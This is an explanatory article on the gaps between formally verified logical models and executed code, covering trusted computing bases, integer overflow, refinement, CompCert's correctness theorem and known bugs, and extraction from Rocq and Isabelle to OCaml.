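# Gaps between verified logical models and the code that actually executes

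## What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. A proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Engineers use formal verification where faults can do serious damage, as in compilers, cryptographic libraries and operating systems, but it takes a great deal of labour. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, puts the first correctness proofs for one operating system kernel at around 20 person-years.

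Proofs are about mathematical objects, and a program running on a processor is not one. Verifying a program therefore means proving a theorem about a mathematical model of it. The theorem can be true of the model while the machine does something else. Proposals to make AI systems provably safe also need to connect the model to the machine.

### Specifications, models and kernels

Swierstra's *How to believe a verified program?* divides a verified program into three parts: the program, a specification in some formal logic, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

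A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. For a sorting routine, it might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input. Both requirements are needed, because a routine that always returns an empty list meets the first. In s2n-bignum, Amazon's library of arithmetic routines for cryptography, each specification has a precondition (the code is in memory and the inputs are in the right places), a postcondition (the output buffer holds the correct result, for instance the remainder when m × n is divided by a fixed prime) and a frame condition, which lists the only parts of the machine's state that may be different when the code finishes.

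The logical model is what the proof is about. It is often a function defined in a proof assistant, or a state machine. It can also be much closer to the hardware. The s2n-bignum proofs, for example, are about particular sequences of bytes, together with a mathematical description of how a processor executes them. The executed code is the machine instructions that run in deployment and every library and runtime service they use.

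A proof assistant is software for writing and checking definitions and proofs. Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light are examples. Users seldom write out every logical step. Automated search procedures, some of them large and intricate, assemble the steps, and a small program called the kernel then accepts or rejects the result. A bug in the search procedures can therefore waste the user's time, but it cannot create a false theorem. In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the kernel works out which statement that expression proves and compares it with the statement the user wrote. In HOL Light, every theorem has to pass through a kernel of about 400 lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms.

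None of this requires the program to run at full speed, or at all. The kernel can evaluate a definition by its own rules, usually slowly. To get a fast program that can also read files and use a network, the user compiles the definition, translating it into machine instructions, typically in several stages. Lean's compiler produces C, and a C compiler such as Clang turns the C into an executable. The kernel checks neither stage, and compilers have bugs like any other software. Ringer and colleagues mention that Csmith, a test generator, found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compiler systems.

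The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proved claim to hold of the running system, though nothing in the proof establishes that it is. The term comes from computer security, where Rushby introduced it in 1981. How large the base is depends on the claim, and *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, keeps two claims apart. Somebody who only wants to know that a theorem about a program is true has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel that checked the proof, and the computer on which the kernel ran. Somebody who wants to rely on the compiled program takes on three more assumptions, in a list that the guide takes from Mario Carneiro, a contributor to Lean:

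- any replacement code matches the definitions it replaces;
- the Lean compiler preserves the program's meaning on the way to C;
- the C compiler preserves it on the way to machine code.

### A midpoint function, proved and then run

Suppose someone needs the midpoint of two natural numbers, rounded down, and writes it in Lean:

```
def mid (l h : Nat) : Nat := (l + h) / 2
```

The specification is that the midpoint lies between the two numbers:

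```
theorem mid_between (l h : Nat) (ordered : l ≤ h) :
    l ≤ mid l h ∧ mid l h ≤ h
```

If l ≤ h, then 2l ≤ l + h ≤ 2h. Halving all three terms gives the result, since rounding down cannot push the middle term below l. The theorem holds for every pair of values of type `Nat`, Lean's type of natural numbers. The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* defines these as zero and every number reached from it by repeatedly taking the successor, with no upper bound apart from the computer's memory.

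The same formula can give the wrong midpoint on unsigned 64-bit integers, which range from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. When a sum is too large, the processor drops the part that does not fit, so the result wraps around to the bottom of the range. If l = 2⁶³ and h = 2⁶³ + 2, the true sum is 2⁶⁴ + 2 and the true midpoint is 2⁶³ + 1. The processor instead computes a sum of 2 and a midpoint of 1, which is far below l.

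The kernel checked that for all natural numbers l and h with l ≤ h, half their sum, rounded down, lies between them. The user believes that whenever this program, on this computer, receives l and h with l ≤ h, the number it returns lies between them. The counterexample doesn't contradict the theorem, because the machine computes a different function, ((l + h) mod 2⁶⁴) / 2. For inputs that fit in 64 bits, the two functions agree exactly when l + h < 2⁶⁴. Proving that every call satisfies this missing premise would extend the theorem to the machine's arithmetic. This would be a small case of refinement, the relation in which an abstract model allows every behaviour of a concrete system.

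Lean's compiled code handles `Nat` with a library for integers of any size, so `mid` compiled in the ordinary way returns the right answer for these inputs. The wraparound happens when somebody rewrites the function in C with 64-bit integers, or chooses a translation that maps natural numbers to machine integers for speed. Rocq comes with such a translation to OCaml. *Library Coq.extraction.ExtrOcamlNatInt* warns that getting efficient certified programs this way is "definitively *not* a good idea", since OCaml's `int` is bounded and users must make sure that no number exceeds the maximum. The file is mainly for testing and prototyping.

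In *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct on paper and then tested it. Two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the search had an overflow bug in its midpoint calculation, and that his own version for Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The faulty line was `(low + high) / 2`. With Java's signed 32-bit integers, the sum can overflow to a negative number once an array has about a billion elements, a size that was inconceivable when Bentley wrote. Bloch suggested `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, which avoids computing the large sum. His first repair for C and C++ still overflowed a signed addition, and the C standard leaves the result of that undefined, so a programmer cannot count on it to wrap. He corrected the repair in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

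Another remedy is to put the wrapping into the model. The Lean Language Reference's *Fixed-Precision Integers* describes types whose logical model is a fixed-length bit string. `mid_between` would be unprovable if stated for the 64-bit type, and trying to prove it would lead directly to inputs like those above.

### Three separate questions

A document from mlkem-native, an implementation of the ML-KEM standard for establishing secret keys, describes three gaps that the project's proofs leave open: between the formal specification and what people wanted, between the formal model and the real system, and between a proof that a tool has accepted and one that is sound. The wrapped midpoint is an example of only the second gap, because its specification was reasonable and its proof was valid, but the model did not match the machine.

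A specification can be too weak to capture what somebody meant. A function that ignores `h` and always returns `l` also satisfies `mid_between`, and a binary search that used it would return correct answers but be as slow as checking the items one by one. In mlkem-native, the specifications are stronger for the assembly than for the C code. Those for the assembly routines on the two main processor families define the result each routine must compute. The proofs about the C code mostly cover memory safety and the absence of undefined behaviour. No machine-checked proof establishes that the C code computes what the standard requires, so the developers rely on tests for that.

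Specifications can also be wrong. Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, spent a year moving the proofs of an Amazon C library to other verification tools. The library had 169 proofs, covering more than 20,000 lines. They found no new bugs in the library but multiple errors in its specifications, and their reports led to a large review at Amazon that found many similar errors. No kernel can catch this kind of error. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

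Proof assistants are best at checking whether a proof is valid. The mlkem-native developers know of no soundness bug in HOL Light's kernel since 2003. For their C code they use CBMC, an automatic checker that has no small kernel. A bug anywhere in its translation of C or in the solvers it uses could produce a false "verified" result, and the developers call its guarantee fundamentally weaker. Lean now ships with several independently written kernels, and its manual recommends using more than one to check any possibly malicious proof, a category that includes AI-generated proofs nobody has reviewed.

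From here on, the subject is the match between the model and the running system. Even proofs about bytes don't guarantee that match. The assembly proofs in mlkem-native use the same processor models as s2n-bignum. People wrote these models by hand from the manufacturers' manuals, and the models leave out caches and speculative execution (work that a processor does in advance on a guess). The proofs also cover only the bytes that one particular build produced. Most users assemble the source on their own systems, where a different assembler may produce different bytes. The developers have seen some assemblers swap the operands of an addition instruction to save space. The swap is harmless because addition gives the same result in either order, but the theorem no longer covers the resulting bytes, and mlkem-native has no systematic check that downstream users could use to detect the difference.

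The seller of a verified library decides how much of this to tell buyers. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that he had learned to resist simplifying the guarantees for a larger audience, and that his company, Cryspen, had begun revising its documentation accordingly.

### Where model and code part

Model and executed code come apart in five main places.

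- Extraction is the automatic production of a program in an ordinary language from definitions in a proof assistant.
- Lifting goes the other way, translating existing source code into a proof assistant so that people can verify it there.
- An override is an instruction to the code generator to run a different implementation in place of a definition that has its own logical body.
- A foreign function is one that somebody wrote in another language, and of which the proof assistant has only the type and whatever its users assume about it.
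- Runtime substitution is the replacement, beneath every program, of the model's numbers, arrays, memory and other services by the ones the machine provides.

These cases differ in whether the function has a logical body (a definition inside the proof assistant that proofs can use) and in who supplies the code that runs.

| | Logical body? | Who supplies what runs? | The midpoint as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
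| Extraction | Yes; the user wrote it | An automatic translator | Rocq turns `mid` into OCaml |
| Lifting | Yes; a translator made it from the source code | The original programmer, through the usual compiler | `mid` began as a C function |
| Override | Yes | Whoever wrote the replacement | A hand-tuned routine runs instead of `mid` |
| Foreign function | No | Whoever wrote the outside code | Lean has only the type of `mid`, and a C library computes it |
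| Runtime substitution | Yes | The makers of the language, for all programs alike | The `+` inside `mid` runs as a routine from an arithmetic library |

The syntax does not always show whether a function is an override or a foreign function. Lean's `extern` annotation makes the compiler use outside code, and a programmer can attach it to any function. On a function with a definition, it creates an override, and a proof about the definition may not hold for the replacement. On a constant declared `opaque`, it creates a foreign function. Jiang (2024), in *What does `opaque` do?*, asked the Lean community what the many `opaque` and `extern` markings on its floating-point numbers meant, and Henrik Böving answered that `opaque` gives the logical part of Lean a name and a type. A proof about the sum of two such numbers therefore had no definition to unfold. A second Lean annotation, `implemented_by`,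 also creates overrides, and according to Lean's documentation, the replacement "is not checked to be equivalent to the original definition".

An override and a runtime substitution differ in scope. Lean's manual also uses "overridden" for the built-in addition of natural numbers, but in that case the language's developers supply the fast version and every program gets it, whether or not its author knows. Every program also gets the runtime's memory management. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Run-Time Code*, the runtime allocates space and counts references to each object, and neither step appears in a definition like `mid`.

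One program can pass through several of these places. When Rocq extracts the midpoint function `mid` to OCaml, it translates the function's body, and an override replaces the verified addition with OCaml's own `+`, which the developers label "uncertified". Even if the translator renders the rest of `mid` faithfully, the sum will still wrap on overflow.

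## When a proof about a model carries over to an implementation

The midpoint theorem needed only one extra premise, l + h < 2⁶⁴, to hold on a 64-bit machine. A server or an operating system runs for months and reacts to inputs that nobody can list in advance, so no single inequality will connect its model to its code. Refinement connects them by comparing everything the model and the code can do.

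Write Beh(X) for the set of behaviours of a system X. A behaviour is what an outside observer could record of one run: the inputs and outputs in order and, in many definitions, whether the run ended. A concrete system C refines an abstract system A when

Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(A).

A safety property rules out some bad event, such as a lift moving with its doors open. If every behaviour of A has the property, so does every behaviour of C:

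1. Any behaviour b of C is also a behaviour of A, because C refines A.
2. Every behaviour of A has the property, so b has it.

Every behaviour of C must be a behaviour of A, but not the reverse, so C can settle choices that A leaves open. For example, A may allow several responses to a request while C always gives the same one. The definition can also be too weak. If behaviours include unfinished runs, a program that never does anything refines every model and inherits all their safety properties. If behaviours also record whether a run stops or continues forever, an idle program no longer refines every model, and guarantees that something will eventually happen also carry over to C.

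### Comparing single steps

Most systems have infinitely many behaviours, so a proof of inclusion cannot go through them one by one. Forward simulation is a method that compares single steps instead. Whoever writes the proof chooses a relation R between the states of C and the states of A, and shows that it meets two conditions:

- **Initial condition.** For every initial state c of C, there is an initial state a of A such that R(c, a).
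- **Step condition.** Whenever R(c, a) holds and C can move from c to c′ with a visible event e, A can move from a to some a′ with the same event, and R(c′, a′) holds.

If a step of C has no visible event, A may stay in its current state. A can then follow any run of C. It starts in a state related to C's, and each step leads to another pair of related states, so the two runs show the same events.

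For example, let A be a clock that must alternate between "tick" and "tock". It has two states, even and odd, and starts in even. Let C be a two-bit counter with the four states 0, 1, 2 and 3, which starts at 0. R relates 0 and 2 to even, and 1 and 3 to odd. The initial condition holds because R relates 0 to even. The step condition needs four checks:

| Step of C | Event | Matching step of A |
|---|---|---|
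| 0 → 1 | tick | even → odd |
| 1 → 2 | tock | odd → even |
| 2 → 3 | tick | even → odd |
| 3 → 0 | tock | odd → even |

All four checks succeed, so the counter never ticks twice in a row. The last row is a wraparound, which causes no problem here. If the counter had only three states and went from 2 back to 0 with a tick, A would have to move to odd, but R relates 0 to even, so the check would fail. No other relation would work, because this counter does tick twice in a row, once when it leaves 2 and again when it leaves 0.

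Refinement can hold even when no forward simulation exists. This can happen if A makes a choice earlier than C does, and the proof then needs another method.

Refinement is transitive, since Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(B) and Beh(B) ⊆ Beh(A) imply Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(A). As Morgan (2009) notes in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering*, a program refined in several successive steps is still a refinement of the original.

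Chaining proofs also lets specialists work separately. *Modular Verification for Computer Security* (Appel, 2016) describes a proof about OpenSSL's code for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages with a secret key. Appel proved that the C code for the underlying hash function implements a formal version of the published standard, and Beringer did the same for HMAC itself. Ye proved the standards equivalent to the description in the cryptographers' original paper. Petcher proved that HMAC as described there is secure if, as is usually assumed, an attacker with limited computing power and no key cannot tell the hash function's output from random data. The four needed little communication except about the specifications that connected their proofs.

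Two proofs can be joined only if they use exactly the same definition of the layer between them. The team behind seL4, a verified operating system kernel, could not be certain that its proofs used the same interpretation of the C standard as the verified compiler CompCert.

### The theorem about CompCert

CompCert compiles nearly all of the C language to assembly code for several families of processor. Its developers wrote most of it in Rocq and proved it correct there. Let S be a source program and T the assembly program that CompCert makes from it. The theorem is:

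If CompCert compiles S to T without reporting an error, then every observable behaviour of T improves on some behaviour that the semantics of C allows for S.

A program's observable behaviour consists of its input and output, its accesses to volatile variables (memory that hardware or other programs may also use), and whether and how it terminates. It does not include execution time or memory use.

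In CompCert's *Module Complements*, a compiled behaviour "improves on" a source behaviour if the two are identical, or if the source behaviour goes wrong after some sequence of events and the compiled behaviour begins with that same sequence. A program goes wrong when it does something that C gives no meaning to, such as reading outside an array. If the source program S can never go wrong, the behaviours must be identical, and the theorem reduces to plain refinement, Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S), where T is the compiled program.

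The theorem assumes that the source program has no undefined behaviour, and CompCert does not check this. The programmer has to rule out undefined behaviour by other means, such as a proof about the source or a static analyser. Requiring every behaviour of the compiled program to be a behaviour of the source, even when the source is faulty, would have ruled out useful optimizations. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives the example of a division by zero whose result the program never uses. The source goes wrong at the division, but a compiler that removes unused code deletes the division, and the compiled program carries on.

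Under refinement, if every behaviour of the source program S satisfies a specification that excludes going wrong, so does every behaviour of the compiled program T. Refinement is stronger than this result requires. Leroy points out that if the specification is "print a prime number", a compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11, and the specification would still hold. But if a compiler only had to preserve specifications, its correctness would depend on what each customer had specified.

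The theorem does not promise that compilation will succeed. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

The developers proved the theorem separately for each of 15 compilation passes and chained the results. In CompCert, "forward simulation" means that each step of the source program S has a match in the compiled code T. Such proofs are easier because they can follow the structure of the source program, but they show only that T can do what S does, and T might do other things as well. The assembly language is deterministic, so T has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, and that behaviour must be the one it shares with S.

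C is not deterministic, because the standard often lets the compiler choose the order of evaluation within an expression. The proof in CompCert's *Module Compiler* therefore starts with an extra step that fixes one order and shows that the resulting behaviours are among those that C allows.

The chain starts inside the compiler with a syntax tree, a data structure that represents the source program, after preprocessing, parsing, type-checking and elaboration (a stage that simplifies the code and annotates it with types). Much of the parser has its own proof. The chain ends at another tree, which represents assembly instructions. Unverified code then prints these instructions as text, and an external assembler and linker produce the executable. The developers estimate that their proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including all the optimizations.

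The theorem also covers source files that CompCert compiles separately and then links. It does not apply when another compiler compiles one of the files, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. CompCert is designed to follow each platform's conventions for passing values between functions, but nobody has formalized the conventions that other compilers follow.

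### Secrets, time and memory

Refinement preserves properties that each behaviour has or lacks on its own. It doesn't preserve secrecy in general, because secrecy depends on how behaviours compare across different secrets. For example, suppose a model can output either 0 or 1 whatever the value of its one secret bit, so the output doesn't reveal the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit refines this model but leaks the secret.

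Let h be the secret bit and v a variable that everybody can read. The specification A sets v to 0 or 1 by a free choice. The implementation C sets v to h. Writing each behaviour as a pair (h, v),

Beh(A) = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}

Beh(C) = {(0,0), (1,1)}

so C refines A. Somebody who runs A and sees v = 1 learns nothing about h, because (0,1) and (1,1) are both possible. Somebody who runs C and sees v = 1 knows that h is 1. Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, discusses this as the refinement paradox and credits it to a 1988 paper by Jacob.

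The two-line argument for safety properties fails here because (1,1) reveals the secret only if (0,1) is impossible, and refinement may remove (0,1). The free choice in the specification left a decision to the programmer and also kept an attacker uncertain of the secret while the program ran, but refinement treats every choice only as a decision for the programmer.

In another, less obvious example from Morgan, three diners want to find out whether one of them paid the bill, without learning who. Each pair flips a coin that the third diner cannot see. Each diner then announces the exclusive-or of the two coins they can see and a bit that is 1 if they paid. When the diners combine the three announcements by exclusive-or, the coins cancel and the result is 1 exactly if one of them paid. An implementation could use ordinary arithmetic instead, with each diner announcing one coin minus the other,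 plus the bit for having paid. The coins still cancel when the announcements are added, and the remainder of the total on division by 2 is still the right answer. By the usual definition, this version is a correct refinement. But a diner who paid and sees coins 1 and 0 may announce 2, which reveals that they paid, because a diner who did not pay can never announce more than 1.

To exclude such cases, Morgan adds to the program's state a set H of the values h could still have, given what an observer has seen so far. A refinement may make H larger but not smaller. In the example with one bit, H is {0, 1} after the free choice and {h} after the copy, so the copy is no longer a refinement. The repair is strict enough that a program that copies h into v and immediately overwrites v with 0 still counts as leaking, because an observer might have looked in between.

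The specification for HMAC avoids the paradox because it is a function with exactly one output for each input, so an implementation can't leak the key through its choice of output. The implementation could still leak the key through timing, because the specification describes only outputs.

Programmers of cryptographic code try to prevent timing leaks by writing in constant-time style, so that secrets affect neither which branches the program takes nor which memory addresses it uses. A compiler can undo this by turning branch-free code into a branch, without changing the program's output. The survey *Formalization of security* (2026) reports that mainstream compilers do this. It also reports machine-checked proofs that two verified compilers, Jasmin and a slightly modified CompCert, preserve constant-time code. These properties needed additional proofs because the original theorem does not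 cover timing. Other researchers have extended CompCert to bound a program's worst-case running time, relative to a model of how long each machine instruction takes.

When memory runs out, the machine can behave in a way that the model excludes. CompCert's model has infinite memory, and in it `malloc`, the C function that requests a block of memory, always succeeds. On a real machine, `malloc` can fail and return a null pointer, and careful programs check for this. Monniaux and Boulmé observe that a verified optimization could, in theory, delete such a check as unnecessary, though they know of none in CompCert that does. A variant named CompCertS removes the assumption of infinite memory, but it required a large extension of the compiler. Carbonneaux and colleagues took a narrower approach, modifying CompCert to prove limits on how much stack space the machine code uses, so that a user can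 check in advance that the program will fit.

### Where the bugs were

CompCert has had bugs, some of which made it silently produce wrong code. Two investigations, eleven years apart, give a good idea of where the bugs were.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, their generator of random C programs. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one compiler disagreed with the majority, they suspected a bug in it. The comparison makes sense only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and any dependence on 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. It does so by analysing each program during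 generation and inserting run-time checks. Majority voting could miss an error that most compilers share, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" covers more than 325 bugs reported to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu miscompiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

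The researchers found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in its unverified front end. One made the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true, evaluate to false. Two more bugs involved the stack, which holds a function's local variables. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on offsets, so CompCert produced instructions with offsets that were too large. The assembler rejected them, as the developers had assumed it would. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

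Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs, found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimizes the program, although it found some there in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code error. This is strong evidence for the proofs, though Csmith's programs used only part of C, with no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation.

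Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover the integer type conversions that had caused trouble. Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed the official releases and two extended versions, CompCert-KVX and CompCert-SSA, and found no bugs in the verified parts. Most of the known bugs were in the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. Two were in elaboration, and a few subtle ones were in the descriptions of processors.

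Some of the printing bugs were simple mistakes. CompCert printed certain fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a × b + c in one step, with their arguments in the wrong order. CompCert-KVX printed "nand" instructions as "and". Both bugs went unnoticed for a while because compiled programs rarely use these instructions. Random testing eventually exposed the second.

Expansion is harder to get right. The verified part of CompCert treats some operations, such as copying a block of memory, as single instructions, and unverified OCaml code later expands each into a sequence of real instructions. The expansion for memory copies incorrectly tested whether two registers were the same, which produced wrong code on four processor families. Neither the assembler nor the linker reported an error.

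These sequences also overwrite registers, and the Rocq description of the assembly language has to list which ones. For several operations the list was incomplete. No wrong code seems to have resulted, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the missing registers. But one of them could hold a function's return address, which many compilers skip saving in functions that call no others. If somebody had added this optimization to CompCert for the affected processors, every proof would still have gone through, because the proofs rely on the Rocq description, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place on the real processor.

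Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs caused by extraction to OCaml or by the axioms that connect the extracted code to handwritten OCaml. They conclude that researchers give these topics more attention than CompCert's reliability requires. They would prioritize checking the descriptions of each processor and its calling conventions against the real platform. They recommend ordinary systematic testing for the printing stage.

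Monniaux and Boulmé call it perilous to generalize from one project to other verified software. They think CompCert may be the only major project that uses Rocq's extractor, so the extractor has had little testing elsewhere. Raw bug counts also somewhat overstate CompCert's reliability relative to GCC and LLVM, because it performs fewer optimizations and so has fewer places where bugs can occur. The absence of errors in CompCert's optimizations is better evidence, because Csmith tested all the compilers for such errors in the same way.

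CompCert is unusually easy to connect to its proof because it just reads a file, computes and writes a file. It calls some handwritten OCaml, for instance to decide which variables to keep in registers, but its developers avoided axioms about what that code returns. Where correctness depends on the result, verified code can check it. A server that has to trust what an operating system reports about its disk or network can't check those reports in the same way, and its bugs may well be in different places from CompCert's.

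## Extraction: generating programs from a proof assistant

CompCert is a Rocq program that its developers extract to OCaml, link with handwritten OCaml, and compile with the ordinary OCaml compiler. Christine Paulin-Mohring introduced extraction in 1989. Rocq's present extractor, which goes back to Pierre Letouzey's 2004 thesis, can produce OCaml, Haskell or Scheme. Nobody has proved this extractor correct, so it is part of the trusted computing base of every program it generates.

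### From a Rocq definition to OCaml

Suppose a waiting room has ten seats, and a function returns the number of free seats when fewer than ten people are sitting:

```
Definition room (x : {n : nat | n < 10}) : nat :=
  10 - proj1_sig x.
```

The type `{n : nat | n < 10}` contains the natural numbers below 10. Each value is a pair of a number and a proof that the number is below 10, and `proj1_sig` returns the number. It is easy to prove that `room x` is at least 1.

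Extraction begins with erasure, which removes types and replaces each proof with a dummy value, written □ and pronounced "box". Dima (2025) explains in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq’s extraction pipeline* that this doesn't affect the results because the type system prevents computed values from depending on the value of a proof. For example, a pair of 3 and a proof about 3 becomes (3, □). Since the box carries no information, Rocq's extractor simplifies the pair to 3.

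Extraction has to keep some boxes. Suppose a function's only argument is a proof that an impossible situation has occurred. If erasure deleted the argument, the function would become an ordinary expression, and OCaml would evaluate it immediately, even though nobody could supply the proof.

The extractor then renames any identifiers that clash with OCaml's reserved words and prints the program. For `room`, the output amounts to this:

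```
let room x = sub ten x
```

Here `sub` is the extracted subtraction function and `ten` stands for the number 10. In the real output, 10 is a chain of ten successors ending in zero, because the extractor copies Rocq's definition of natural numbers unless the user asks for a faster representation.

Many Rocq programs have no valid type in OCaml. For example, a Rocq function can return a boolean when its input is 0 and a number otherwise, but an OCaml function needs a single return type. In such cases the extractor inserts `Obj.magic`, a cast that makes OCaml's type checker accept a value at any type. *Extracting Smart Contracts Tested and Verified in Coq* (2020) has an example that needs the cast even though its types don't depend on values. OCaml's type system normally prevents a program from treating a number as a function or corrupting memory, but where the extractor has inserted `Obj.magic`,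 safety depends on Rocq's type checker and the extractor instead.

The OCaml compiler turns the printed program into machine code. Rocq's developers chose to leave as much of the work as possible to OCaml, including optimization and memory management. Lean's compiler, by contrast, performs many optimizations itself.

### Isabelle's code generator

Isabelle generates programs from theorems. The user selects equations that Isabelle has proved, such as `mid l h = (l + h) div 2`, and the code generator prints them as function definitions in Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala. Running the program amounts to repeatedly replacing the left side of an equation with its right side. If the program returns 4 for `mid 3 5`, the equations it used form a proof that `mid 3 5 = 4`.

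The equations don't guarantee that the program will return anything. The equation `f x = f x` is a theorem for every function `f`, but a program that uses it as a definition runs forever.

In Isabelle/HOL, the most widely used form of Isabelle, programs don't contain proofs and the type system resembles that of Standard ML. The generator therefore has no proofs to erase and doesn't need Rocq's unsafe casts. It still has to translate the equations faithfully, and the kernel doesn't check the translation. Hupel and Nipkow verified a translation from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. However, *Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) notes that the mathematical description of Isabelle/HOL in that proof has no formal link to Isabelle/HOL itself.

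### When extraction is correct but the program is wrong

The extracted `room` has the OCaml type `nat -> nat`, which omits the bound on its input, so an OCaml programmer can call it with 11. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so the function returns 0, although the theorem guarantees a result of at least 1. The extraction is still correct, because the OCaml function agrees with the Rocq function on every number below 10, and the Rocq function can't be applied to 11.

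An excluded value can also enter through a constant. Monniaux and Boulmé declare a constant of type `{n : nat | n < 10}` in Rocq, leave it undefined, and tell the extractor to use the OCaml number 11. The extractor accepts this because the constant's type has become plain `nat`. Code that relies on the bound may then reach a case that its author proved impossible. The extractor translates such cases as `assert false`, which stops the program with an exception. Monniaux and Boulmé think stopping is better than returning an output that contradicts a theorem. But `room` contains no impossible case, so it returns the wrong number.

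A programmer can prevent the error by exporting a wrapper that accepts any natural number but calls `room` only if the number is below 10. Andrici and Hriţcu's group has built two frameworks, SCIO\* and SecRef\*, that turn many such conditions into run-time checks for programs in F\*, another language for writing verified software. Some conditions are harder to test. For instance, no finite number of calls can establish that an outside function will always return the same output for the same input.

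Real numbers caused a different mismatch in a verified implementation of Shor's algorithm, a method for factoring integers on a quantum computer. In *A Formally Certified End-to-End Implementation of Shor's Factorization Algorithm*, Peng, Hietala and colleagues (2022) wrote both the quantum and the classical parts in Rocq and extracted them to an OCaml program that generates a quantum circuit for a given input and processes the measurements. Their proofs use Rocq's exact real numbers, which the library introduces through axioms. The extractor therefore had no definitions to translate, so they configured it to use OCaml's floating-point numbers instead.

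The proofs then assume that floating-point numbers have the same properties as real numbers, which is false. For example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ in double-precision arithmetic gives 10¹⁶ again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and report that they saw no errors from it in testing. For future work, they suggest redoing the proof with a formal model of floating-point numbers.

Their tests could have missed a fairly large error. The quantum part of the algorithm finds the order of a number a modulo N, the smallest positive r for which aʳ leaves remainder 1 on division by N. The proof guarantees that one attempt succeeds with probability at least

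4e⁻² / (π² ⌊log₂ N⌋⁴),

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 7, this is 0.34%. In 100,000 simulated runs with a = 3 and N = 7, 28.40% of attempts found the correct order, 6. Rounding could have reduced the success rate a great deal and the result would still have been above the proved minimum. On the other hand, anyone can check a proposed factor by division, so rounding errors in the circuit mainly threaten the guarantee about how often the algorithm succeeds.

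### Proving extraction correct

The MetaCoq project, now called MetaRocq, formalizes Rocq's type theory inside Rocq. Its members wrote a type checker for Rocq in Rocq and proved it correct. According to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), their first attempt to extract the checker failed because OCaml's type checker rejected the generated code. They had to change the Rocq definitions, and their next step was to verify erasure itself.

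The reason for verifying the type checker was similar. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) reports that people have found an average of one critical bug in Rocq per year. The original verified checker, described in *Coq Coq Correct!*, does not cover Rocq's module system or one of Rocq's forms of polymorphism.

The theorem about erasure concerns programs that return first-order data, such as booleans or lists of natural numbers, which contain no functions:

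If a program t evaluates to v, then the erased version of t evaluates to the erased version of v.

The proof assumes that evaluation in Rocq's type theory always terminates, as Arends (2025) explains in *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq*. Rocq cannot prove this about its own full theory, because such a proof would also establish the theory's consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out for a consistent theory of this strength.

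Erasure produces a program in λ□ ("lambda-box"), a small untyped language. Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau (2024), in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*, continued the proof from there. OCaml has no formal specification, so they could not state a theorem about OCaml source code. They translated λ□ into Malfunction, a language close to one the OCaml compiler uses internally, and gave Malfunction a formal semantics. Malfunction has no type checker, so the translation needs no `Obj.magic`.

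Forster and colleagues proved two main results. If a Rocq program returns first-order data, the compiled program returns the corresponding value. If a function takes and returns only first-order data, OCaml programs can call it safely as long as they pass arguments of the right type. The announcement *Verified Extraction for Coq 8.19* adds that the program must be closed, meaning it has no missing parts, and must not use axioms. Its definitions can use any of Rocq's types.

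The restriction to first-order data is necessary. Arends takes an example from the 2024 work in which a harmless-looking OCaml function crashes a correctly extracted program. In simplified notation, the Rocq program has three functions:

```
pick b  = if b then (the identity on booleans) else 0
use b v = if b then v true else false
run f   = use (f ()) (pick (f ()))
```

Rocq's types can express that the value v is a function if b is true and a number if b is false. In Rocq, `f ()` returns the same result both times, so `use` always receives a value of the right type.

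An OCaml function can keep a hidden variable and return false on the first call and true on the second. OCaml generally evaluates arguments from right to left, so this happens:

1. The right-hand `f ()` returns false, and `pick` returns 0.
2. The left-hand `f ()` returns true.
3. `use` applies 0 to `true` as if 0 were a function, and the program crashes with a memory error.

OCaml's type checker cannot prevent this, because the outside function has the type that `run` requires, a function from unit to booleans. Letouzey's older correctness result for extraction excludes the case by requiring every function passed in from outside to behave like some Rocq function. This condition is reasonable, but OCaml does not check it. Programmers using the verified pipeline can avoid the problem by exporting only functions on first-order data.

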